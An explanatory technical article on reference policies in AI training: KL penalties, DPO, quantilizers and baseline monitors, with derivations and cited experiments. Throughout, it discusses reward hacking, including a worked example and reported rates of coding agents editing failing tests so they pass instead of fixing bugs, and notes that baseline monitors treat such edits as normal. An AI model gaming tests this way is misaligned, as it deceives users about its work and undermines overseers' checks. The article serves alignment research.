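# The Reference Policy as an Unexamined Specification in AI Training and Monitoring

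## What a reference policy is and where it is used

A reference policy is a policy that developers use as a baseline to measure how far another policy departs from it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy over text because it assigns a probability to every possible response to any prompt. Several methods for training, assessing and monitoring AI systems depend on a reference policy, and in each case somebody has to choose it.

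### How a language model comes to have a reference

To build an assistant, developers start with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. They then train it to imitate examples of good responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and improve on the imitation with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the usual recipe for RLHF. Developers freeze a copy of the fine-tuned model, or of the base model, to serve as the reference. They ask people to compare pairs of responses, and they fit a reward model to the answers so that the difference between two responses' scores predicts which one people will prefer. A difference of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that they prefer the higher-scoring response. Finally, developers train the policy to earn high scores, minus a penalty for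 moving away from the reference.

The score is a proxy reward that only approximates what the designers want. The same is true when an automatic checker replaces the reward model, because a program, for example, can pass its tests and still be wrong. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) calls training with such a checker "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

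The penalty is needed because a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that the results can include repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that ends in an extremely incorrect answer.

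### Measuring the distance

The usual measure of departure from the reference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same responses x,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The natural logarithm gives a result in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, positive otherwise, and has no upper limit.

Suppose that the reference Q answers a certain prompt in English with probability 0.9 and in French with probability 0.1, while the trained policy P uses each language half the time. Then

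KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

With the distributions swapped, the result is

KL(Q ‖ P) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

So KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and the order of the two policies affects which changes it penalises. RLHF normally puts the trained policy first. Developers sample responses from the policy in training and compare the probabilities that the two models give them, so a response that the policy has stopped producing never enters the sample. If the reference model answers in French a tenth of the time and the trained policy never does, KL(P ‖ Q) is only ln(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats. In the opposite order it is infinite. The usual penalty is therefore much larger for new behaviour than for lost behaviour. It would be just as small if the lost tenth were the model's cautious answers.

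The support of a policy is the set of responses to which it gives more than zero probability. If the reference gave zero probability to answers in French and the trained policy gave them even occasionally, KL(P ‖ Q) would be infinite, so no policy with a finite penalty can leave the reference's support. But language models usually give every token some probability, though the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. In practice, a response counts as outside the support when nobody could draw enough samples to see it.

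The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

### Four uses

During training, the penalty just described discourages the model from moving far from the reference. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations use this penalty as of 2026, usually with the instruction-tuned model as the reference and sometimes with an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The penalty is becoming less common elsewhere. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that recent recipes for agents that use tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit it.

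A reference can also be a base distribution to select from. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a base distribution by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. This guarantees a bound on expected harm, but the bound is only as good as the base distribution. Best-of-N, a more familiar related method, draws N responses from the reference and returns the one with the highest score.

Sometimes the reference is a model to compare against. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it based part of its case for the model's safety on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5 and reports no new concerning alignment properties.

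Finally, the reference may be a record of normal behaviour instead of a model. A monitor logs what an agent usually does, such as which files it opens or which tools it calls, and raises an alarm when later behaviour departs from the log.

### Staying close and being no worse

Comparing a policy with the reference can mean checking that it stays close to the reference, which KL measures, or that it does no worse than the reference by the designers' real aims, which KL does not measure. A policy can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

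Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use both ideas but keep them separate. In one test case, a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars influence a larger number of human drivers. The true aim is to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy reward is average speed. The two are correlated under a reference policy that imitates ordinary human driving, which is why average speed looked like a sensible proxy. When the researchers optimized it without any penalty, the cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely, and the true reward fell from about −2,280 for the reference to about −57,380. Laidlaw and colleagues call this reward hacking because the new policy earns less true reward than the reference, regardless of how far it is from the reference.

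In their simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy reward puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step stays close to it action by action, but the small differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on actions brought no improvement over the reference, even at the best penalty weight they tried. A penalty on the states and actions that the policy reaches did much better.

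Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy earns at least as much true reward as the reference if its gain in proxy reward over the reference, measured in standard deviations, is at least √((1 − r²)χ²). Here r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference, and χ² is a measure of divergence that grows faster than KL when a policy does things the reference rarely does. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a gain of 0.6 standard deviations is enough. The theorem applies only to policies that stay within the reference's support, and χ² must be measured over both the states the policy visits and the actions it takes in them.

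Even then, the guarantee is only relative to the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same threshold, defining reward hacking as obtaining a lower true reward than the reference. A policy that repeats every fault of its reference at the same rate therefore does not count as reward hacking.

### A coding agent and a failing test

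In an invented example, a user gives a coding agent a program with a failing test and tells it to make the test pass. The reference policy behaves as follows.

| Response | Probability under the reference | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| Reports that it failed | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| Edits the test so that it passes | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Asks the user what the test should check | 0 | none set |

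If the proxy reward favours a passing test and a short change, editing the test scores highest, even though it leaves the bug in place.

The figures are made up, but the behaviour is real. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives a cheating rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, averaged over 25 scenarios built from ordinary tasks. The rate can be much higher in some circumstances. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Both rates cover cheating of any kind, so they support only the rough size of the 0.10.

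Changing a test is not wrong in itself. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 fixes that coding agents made to slow programs and found that 37% of them changed test files. More than half of the fixes that changed test files only added new test cases. The missing fourth response matters because whether an edit is a repair or a cheat depends on what the test was for.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, so that an agent could pass only by violating its instructions. GPT-5 passed 54% of the time on one set of these tasks. When agents could flag a faulty task for a human and stop, the rate fell to 9%. This option had far less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so it does not solve the problem for every model.

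### In what sense a reference is a specification

A specification defines which behaviour is acceptable. A reference policy does the same wherever the reward and the rules leave a case open. The instruction in the example doesn't specify how often the agent should admit failure or whether it may ask the user a question. The reference determines both, so the agent should admit failure three times in ten and never ask the user a question.

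A reference policy affects the outcome differently in each use. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy is the reference reweighted by reward, so two responses with equal reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference. A quantilizer cannot choose an action that has zero probability under its base distribution. Comparison with an earlier model will not reveal a fault that both models share, and a monitor whose baseline is a log that already contains edited tests will treat the next edited test as normal.

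People can read a written standard, such as "the agent must not change a test without the user's consent", dispute it and check an agent against it. The standard applies regardless of how any existing model behaves. Nobody can read a neural network this way, so when one serves as the standard, people can learn what it requires only by sampling its behaviour.

A KL penalty has the same effect on the trained policy whatever the reason for adding it, and preserving a model's habits makes sense only if they are worth preserving. Besta and colleagues describe the reference model as a fixed baseline that stabilizes optimization, and *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) says the KL penalty preserves prior knowledge and limits reward hacking. Neither mentions acceptable behaviour, so an engineer might object that treating the reference as a standard of behaviour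 makes too much of a technical device. That is a fair account of why the penalty is added, and a weak penalty does leave the reference little influence. But other papers come closer to stating that the reference's behaviour is worth preserving. *From Approximation to Emergence* credits the reference with "a distributional prior over reasonable responses", and the method in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) starts from "a known (reliable) reference policy".

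To examine a reference, developers first need evidence of its origin, including which data and checkpoint it came from and whether the system it is now used to judge helped produce it. They then need to measure its behaviour in the situations that matter and under the conditions of use. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks from 92% to 1% by rewording the prompt, so a rate measured under one prompt is a poor guide to the rate under another. Last, the developers have to state what they trust the reference for. They may have good grounds to trust a fine-tuned model to write fluent, relevant code but none to trust its judgement about when to leave a test unchanged. Writing down that limit shows them which cases still need a written standard.

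## How the KL penalty makes the reference part of the training target

When developers train a model with a KL penalty, they choose a reward and a reference, and the policy that scores best depends on both. An exact formula for that policy shows how much extra reward a response needs to make up for a low probability under the reference, and which responses the policy will never produce, however high their reward.

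### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt, the training objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here the policy π draws the response y, r(y) is its proxy reward, π_ref is the reference policy and β is the KL coefficient. As a sum over all possible responses, the same objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The probabilities π(y) must add up to one. The standard way to maximize a function under such a constraint is to add a term λ·(Σ π(y) − 1), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) follows this route. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

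r(y) − β·( ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0,

and solving for the logarithm gives

ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + c,

where c = λ/β − 1 is the same for every response. Taking exponentials, and choosing c so that the probabilities add up to one, yields the optimal policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp( r(y)/β ).

A zero derivative does not by itself show that π* is the best policy, or the only best one. For that, substitute Z·π*(y) for π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) in the objective, which turns it into

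J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also states that maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing the divergence from π*. The training target is therefore π*, and the reference is one of its two factors.

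The formula is easiest to use as a rule about odds. For any two responses a and b,

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β ).

If a is one-tenth as likely as b under the reference, it needs β·ln 10, or about 2.3β, more reward than b to be as likely as b under the target policy. The larger β is, the more extra reward is needed to offset a low reference probability.

### The reference as a prior

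Bayesian inference has the same form. It multiplies each probability in a prior distribution by a factor for how well the evidence fits, then rescales the result to get a posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the KL-regularized optimum this way. The reference is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the optimal policy is the posterior.

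On this reading, the penalty does more than stabilize training. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In practice it makes text repetitive and less fluent, and they list cases from translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. With the penalty, the optimal policy spreads its probability over many responses, and much of that variety comes from the reference.

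They also separate defining the target distribution from approximating it, two jobs that reinforcement learning usually combines. A model can therefore turn out badly because the target was wrong or because training never reached it. When the target is in doubt, the reference deserves as much suspicion as the reward, where people tend to look, because a bad habit in the prior carries over to the posterior unless the reward penalizes it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, list four things that jointly define the target: the reward, the reference, the type of penalty and its strength.

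The reference also remains part of the target when the only reward is a strict rule. Korbak and colleagues consider a requirement that a dialogue system never curse. Their target gives probability zero to every response that breaks the rule, and all the others keep their relative probabilities from the reference. If developers gave the coding agent from the earlier example a rule against editing tests and no other reward, it would fix the bug two times in three and report failure one time in three, because fixing the bug is twice as likely as reporting failure under the reference.

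Calling the reference a prior is open to question. A prior normally expresses what somebody believes before seeing the evidence, and nobody believes that an agent ought to edit tests one time in ten, even if the fine-tuned model does it that often. Someone who values variety or caution in a model could argue that these belong in the reward, where people can see them, and that keeping the model close to an existing one is a stopgap for a reward that omits them. The reply is that a reward learned from a limited set of comparisons omits a great deal, and that a model trained on human text has learned much about ordinary conduct that nobody would think to score.

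The mathematics is compatible with both views, because a suitable reward can completely cancel the reference's effect on the optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* gives an example in which the optimum equals the desired distribution because the reward exactly offsets the reference's errors. The reward is positive for outputs that the reference produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. To write such a reward, however, developers would have to know where the reference is wrong and by how much, so they would already have the specification that the reference was standing in for.

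Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β. It also does not explain why, in RLHF experiments, expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

### The failing test again

With β = 0.25, the formula gives these results for the coding agent whose user has asked it to make a failing test pass.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward r | π_ref·exp(r/β) | Optimal probability |
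|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | 0.60 | 0.8 | 14.72 | 0.706 |
| Reports that it failed | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.032 |
| Edits the test so that it passes | 0.10 | 1.0 | 5.46 | 0.262 |
| Asks the user what the test should check | 0 | any | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 20.85, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. The probability of editing the test rises from 10% to about 26%, while honest reports of failure nearly disappear. The agent still fixes the bug more often than it edits the test because fixing was six times as likely as editing under the reference. The reward difference of 0.2 divides that ratio by exp(0.8), or about 2.2, which reduces it to 2.7.

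The penalty does discourage constant test editing. An agent that always edited the test would earn the highest reward, 1.0, but would lose 0.25·ln 10 ≈ 0.58 for its distance from the reference and score 0.42, below the reference's own 0.64. However, the optimum still edits the test a quarter of the time and scores 0.76, while an agent that never edits a test, which is what the user presumably wants, can score at most 0.68.

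If the reference instead edits tests only 0.1% of the time, and the probability removed from editing raises the probability of fixing the bug to 0.699, the optimal policy edits tests about 0.3% of the time, compared with 26% before. The rewards and β are unchanged, so the whole difference comes from the reference. The difference remains large for other values of β, though a very small β weakens the better reference's protection.

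| β | Optimal rate of editing if the reference edits 10% of the time | Optimal rate if the reference edits 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.14% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 7.2% |

Developers could instead correct the reward. With the original reference and β = 0.25, they would have to lower the reward for editing by about 1.47, from 1.0 to −0.47, to reduce editing from 26% to 0.1%. Rewarding editing slightly less than fixing would not be enough.

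The probability of asking the user stays at zero whatever the reward, because the formula multiplies the reference's zero by a finite number. A real language model would give the question some tiny probability. If that probability were one in a million, the question would need a reward of about 4.2 for the optimal policy to ask it half the time, on a scale where the best of the other responses earns 1.0. Training would also have trouble discovering that reward, because the policy usually starts as a copy of the reference, and training can't score a response that the policy never samples.

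### The reference inside direct preference optimization

Not every method computes a KL penalty during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of responses that people have compared, without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, obtained it by solving the formula for the optimum the other way round, for the reward:

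r(y) = β·ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β·ln Z.

Only differences in reward matter when people choose between two responses to the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels. What remains is an implicit reward, β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which developers can calculate from the two models' probabilities. DPO adjusts the policy so that these implicit rewards predict people's choices. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, it minimizes

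−ln σ( β·ln( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − β·ln( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The implicit reward for each response depends on how much more likely the model is to give it than the reference was, so a response can earn reward even if it is still unlikely. Suppose the reference gives the better of two responses a probability of 0.001 and the worse one 0.1, and training changes these to 0.01 and 0.05. The better response's implicit reward is now higher by β·ln 20, even though the model is still five times as likely to give the worse one.

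Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that if a share α of people prefer the better of two responses, perfect training multiplies the reference's odds of producing the better response rather than the worse one by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). With β = 0.1 and 60% of people preferring the better response, the multiplier is 1.5^10, or about 58. If the reference favours the worse response by a hundred to one, that response remains more likely even after perfect training.

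Actual training corrects much less. Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO and checked whether each gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. In a typical run with Pythia 2.8B, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly by the time the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point. One reason is that the optimizer can reduce the average loss far more easily by widening the margin on pairs that the reference already ranked correctly. The loss starts at ln 2, about 0.69, for every pair. If the reference gives the worse response a log-probability 50 nats higher, which is possible for long texts, then with β = 0.1 the loss on that pair must fall below 0.007 before the ranking flips.

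So the reference can affect the result in two ways, through the target and through training that stops short of it. The second effect is larger in Chen and colleagues' figures. For four well-known tuned models, perfect training would have ranked at least 93% of the pairs correctly at a middling value of β, but the models ranked only 40–42% correctly. Those last figures are lower because longer texts have lower probabilities whatever their quality, but even with a correction for length the models reached only 53–54%. Chen and colleagues do not treat ranking accuracy as a measure of how good a model is.

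In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied both the strength of the constraint and the reference. They started with fine-tuned versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Tulu 2, and first used each model as its own reference. The scores below are from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The last column gives the share of pairs in which Mistral assigned a higher probability to the preferred response than to the other response.

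| β | Mistral's score | Tulu 2's score | Mistral's ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output | 70.4% |

Weakening the KL penalty improved quality up to a point, after which quality fell quickly. The best values of β, the penalty's weight, were five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that earlier projects had used. At the smallest β, Mistral ranked the most preference pairs correctly but wrote worse answers. Removing the reference from the loss gave a best score of 12.84 and answers about twice as long as DPO's.

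Liu and colleagues then replaced the reference with stronger models. When the reference was a better model built on the same base, scoring 20.55, Mistral improved to 20.25. When it was Llama 3 70B, which scored 34.40, Mistral reached only 15.37, less than when the reference was Mistral itself before DPO. Tulu 2 showed the opposite pattern, improving with Llama 3 as the reference but ending up worse than before training with the stronger Mistral model. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to resemble the model in training, since Tulu 2 descends from an earlier Llama. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because it rests on two small models and a single benchmark. Still, the results show that developers cannot choose a reference for DPO by its quality alone.

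Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that DPO's implicit reward is undefined where the reference assigns zero probability and poorly calibrated where it assigns very little. They add that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, so nothing actively enforces it during training.

### What a KL budget permits

A poor reference makes the training target worse, but a good one may not be enough to make it safe, because a small KL divergence limits rare behaviour much less than one might expect. The penalty still helps, according to Rafailov and colleagues, because it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate.

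Divide all responses into two groups, those that show a certain behaviour and those that do not. Let the behaviour have probability p under the reference and q under the trained policy. Grouping responses can only lower the KL divergence, so

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

The two sides are equal when the policy changes only how often the behaviour occurs and leaves everything else in proportion, so we can use the right-hand side to calculate the worst case. If the reference shows a behaviour once in a million responses and the budget is 10 nats, the policy can show it in about 76% of its responses, because at q = 0.76 the right-hand side is 0.76·ln(760,000) + 0.24·ln(0.24) ≈ 10.29 − 0.34 = 9.95. A budget of 1 nat still allows about 9.5%, and 13.8 nats are enough for the policy to show the behaviour in every response.

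Ten nats spread over a 500-token response is only 0.02 nats per token. Some RLHF implementations work with a budget of this kind by adjusting β during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso describe in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024).

The reward determines whether training produces the permitted increase from one in a million to 76%. By the odds formula, that increase requires a reward advantage of about 15β over the other responses. This is 3.7 at β = 0.25, far outside the range of rewards in the coding example, but only 0.75 at β = 0.05, which is within that range. A reference that rarely produces a behaviour therefore protects against it only if the reward does not strongly favour it.

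A policy incurs little KL penalty for always doing something that the reference already does often. Raising a behaviour's probability from p to 1 adds ln(1/p) to the divergence, which is 2.3 nats for the edited tests. *ARMOR* (2026) describes models that collapse onto shortcuts in this way without a high penalty, provided that the reference already contains the shortcuts. The KL divergence in the opposite direction, which grows when a policy stops doing things that the reference does, rose much more.

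### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward U as the sum of the true utility V and an error X. They found that whether controlling the KL divergence can guarantee a good outcome despite this error depends on how often the reference produces responses with extreme values of X.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Extreme values become rare much faster in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the reference are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an expected reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε. Such a policy acts like the reference except on rare occasions, when it produces a response whose reward is far higher than its quality warrants.

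If the reference policy's rewards have a heavy tail, a trained policy can gain the same expected reward with less KL divergence by exploiting more extreme scores. As a made-up example, suppose a policy gains 10 points of expected reward by producing responses that score above a threshold t with probability 10/t. If the reference's responses exceed t with probability t^(−3), a heavy tail, the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. If they exceed t with probability e^(−t) instead, the divergence is about 10 nats at both thresholds.

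When the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and the true utility is not, expected proxy reward can grow without limit as the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, while true utility ends up no higher than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The formula for π* also fails here, because a truly heavy-tailed reward makes the sum Z infinite for every β, so no optimal policy exists.

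If rewards are light-tailed under the reference, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in expected reward. If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the expected utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Independence between error and utility is a demanding condition, and Kwa and colleagues expect real reward models to violate it. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of utility, but varies widely for middling responses and vanishes for very good and very bad ones. Responses with extremely high scores are then almost all middling ones with inflated rewards, and selecting harder for reward stops improving utility. The edited test also violates independence, because it scores highest by making the test pass without repairing the program, which gives worthless work a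 large error.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring nonsense also failed to find a way to gain much reward while diverging little from the chat model. A policy that gave the best result of that search 1% of the time would have diverged from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gained only about 0.02 in average reward.

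These results are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe two small reward models from 2024 and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible text. The theorems don't depend on them. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as one point for passing all the tests, rules out catastrophic Goodhart, though it doesn't stop a model from editing the tests. Developers also can't always impose a maximum without doing harm. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, whose reward wouldn't reflect the size of huge gains or losses if it were capped.

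### Wording and consequences

KL divergence compares the probabilities of texts and gives no extra weight to differences that matter. Suppose a response contains 20 places where the reference picks between two equivalent phrasings with equal probability, and the trained policy always picks the first. The divergence is 20·ln 2, or about 13.9 nats, though no reader would notice a difference in meaning. Raising the rate of edited tests from 10% to 26% can add as little as 0.11 nats. A penalty on divergence therefore penalizes the change in phrasing much more heavily than the increase in edits.

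Liu and colleagues found that as they lowered β, the probabilities of a small group of tokens moved very far from the reference. The token that ends a response was suppressed the most, so outputs grew longer. They conclude that constraining whole responses does not effectively prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

The problem grows when a model acts over many steps. An agent that departs from the reference by 0.05 nats at each of 200 steps accumulates 10 nats of divergence, and its early choices determine which situations it meets later. The simulated insulin controller that Laidlaw and colleagues studied failed in this way. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee improvement over the reference in general.

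Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize the divergence between the occupancy measures of the trained policy and the reference. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of states, or of states and actions, that it visits over time, with later steps given less weight. The researchers cannot compute the divergence directly, so they train a second network to tell the two policies' states apart and estimate the divergence from its output.

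The results favour the change in all four of their settings with more than one step. In a simulated pandemic, a policy that controlled the level of lockdown scored −12.20 in true reward with the ordinary KL penalty, hardly better than the reference's −12.26. Penalizing the states it reached raised the score to −10.24, still far below the −2.65 achieved by training on the true reward. In a small grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes can get proxy reward without watering them by standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered. The reference scored 5.86, the ordinary penalty gave 6.33, and the best occupancy penalty gave 9.17.

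That best result in the grid world used χ² divergence, the measure in Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee, instead of KL. Raising the one-in-a-million behaviour to 76% produces a KL divergence of 10 nats but a χ² divergence of about 580,000. In their RLHF experiment, which used a larger reward model in place of the true reward, χ² did modestly better than KL, scoring 16.94 against 16.81, while the reference scored 16.37. Kwa and colleagues add that the weakness they found in KL remains when developers apply it to states, so changing what the penalty compares while keeping KL solves only part of the problem.

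Laidlaw and colleagues find that penalties on actions and on states are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because the answer is its only action and nothing follows it. The difference matters for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because their actions affect later states, as the insulin controller's do.

Comparing states ties the penalty more closely to consequences, but the reference still determines which consequences count as normal. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee that the trained policy will be close to the best possible one holds only if the reference was already close to it. The coding agent's reference reaches a state where the repository has an altered test in one run out of ten, so a penalty on unusual states would treat that rate as normal.

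## Quantilizers and the assumption of a safe base distribution

A KL budget limits the average departure from the reference, so a policy can use the whole budget on one rare behaviour. A quantilizer limits every action separately. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in the 2016 paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* as a replacement for agents that always take the action with the highest expected reward. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, which might crash the market on the way to a profit because its reward does not penalize that.

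A quantilizer needs a base distribution D over actions, a proxy reward U and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by U, highest first, and keeps the top ones until their total probability under D reaches q. Then it picks one of them at random, in proportion to D. With q = 1 it copies D, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to D's support. Because q is a fraction of probability rather than of the number of actions, a thousand strange plans that D almost never produces take up almost none of it.

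### The 1/q bound

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. An action wholly inside the top fraction has Q(a) = D(a)/q. The action at the boundary has less than that if only part of its base probability falls inside, and every action below the boundary has zero. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the proxy reward omits. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

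Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ D(a)·c(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. The proof assumes only that c is never negative, so the designers don't need to know what the harm is.

No other kind of policy can guarantee as tight a bound on cost for the same proxy reward. If a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as D does, the bound fails when only that action is costly. Among policies that stay within this limit for every action, the quantilizer gets the most proxy reward, because it raises the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions to the limit first.

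The bound is 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost, so it is useful only if that cost is low. If the base distribution causes a disaster once in ten million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 causes one at most once in ten thousand. If the base distribution causes a disaster once in a thousand decisions, the same bound permits one in every decision. The guarantee also assumes that whatever the proxy omits can only do harm. Hidden benefits complicate it, as Ryan Carey's work, discussed below, shows.

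### The failing test at different values of q

The coding agent's reference policy edits the test 10% of the time, and edited tests earn the highest proxy reward. At q = 0.2, the top fifth is half test edits and half fixes, so the quantilizer edits the test in half of its runs. This is five times the reference policy's rate, the most the bound allows.

Suppose that an edited test is worth nothing to the user, a hidden cost of 1.0, and that the other two rewards are accurate.

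| q | Edits the test | Fixes the bug | Reports failure | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 14% | 86% | 0% | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |

Mild selection helps because the quantilizer makes repairs in cases where the reference policy would have reported failure. As selection gets stronger, edited tests replace those repairs, and by q = 0.2 the quantilizer does worse than the reference policy. Developers who could see only the proxy reward would have no reason to stop at q = 0.7.

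A better base distribution changes the result far more than a better q. With the reference that edits tests only 0.1% of the time, a quantilizer at q = 0.2 edits them 0.5% of the time and has a true value of about 0.80.

### A limit on every action and a limit on the average

A quantilizer with q = e^(−10) can make an action at most about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If a behaviour occurs in one in a million decisions under the base distribution, it occurs in at most 2.2% of the quantilizer's decisions, whereas a KL budget of 10 nats allows it in up to 76%.

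The quantilizer also satisfies that KL budget. Its divergence from the base distribution is the average of ln(Q(a)/D(a)), which cannot exceed 10 because no single term exceeds ln(1/q) = 10. The policy that shows the behaviour 76% of the time has a log-ratio of about 13.5 on the rare behaviour, but its other responses bring the average down to 10. The KL budget permits this policy because it limits only the average, while the quantilizer's limit applies to every action. The quantilizer's 2.2% is still far too high for a catastrophic behaviour.

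### Best-of-N as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-N, which developers already use widely, is close to a quantilizer. It can return a response y only if at least one of the N draws was y, and the probability of that is at most N·π_ref(y). N therefore corresponds to 1/q in the quantilizer's bound, and expected hidden cost is at most N times its value under the reference policy.

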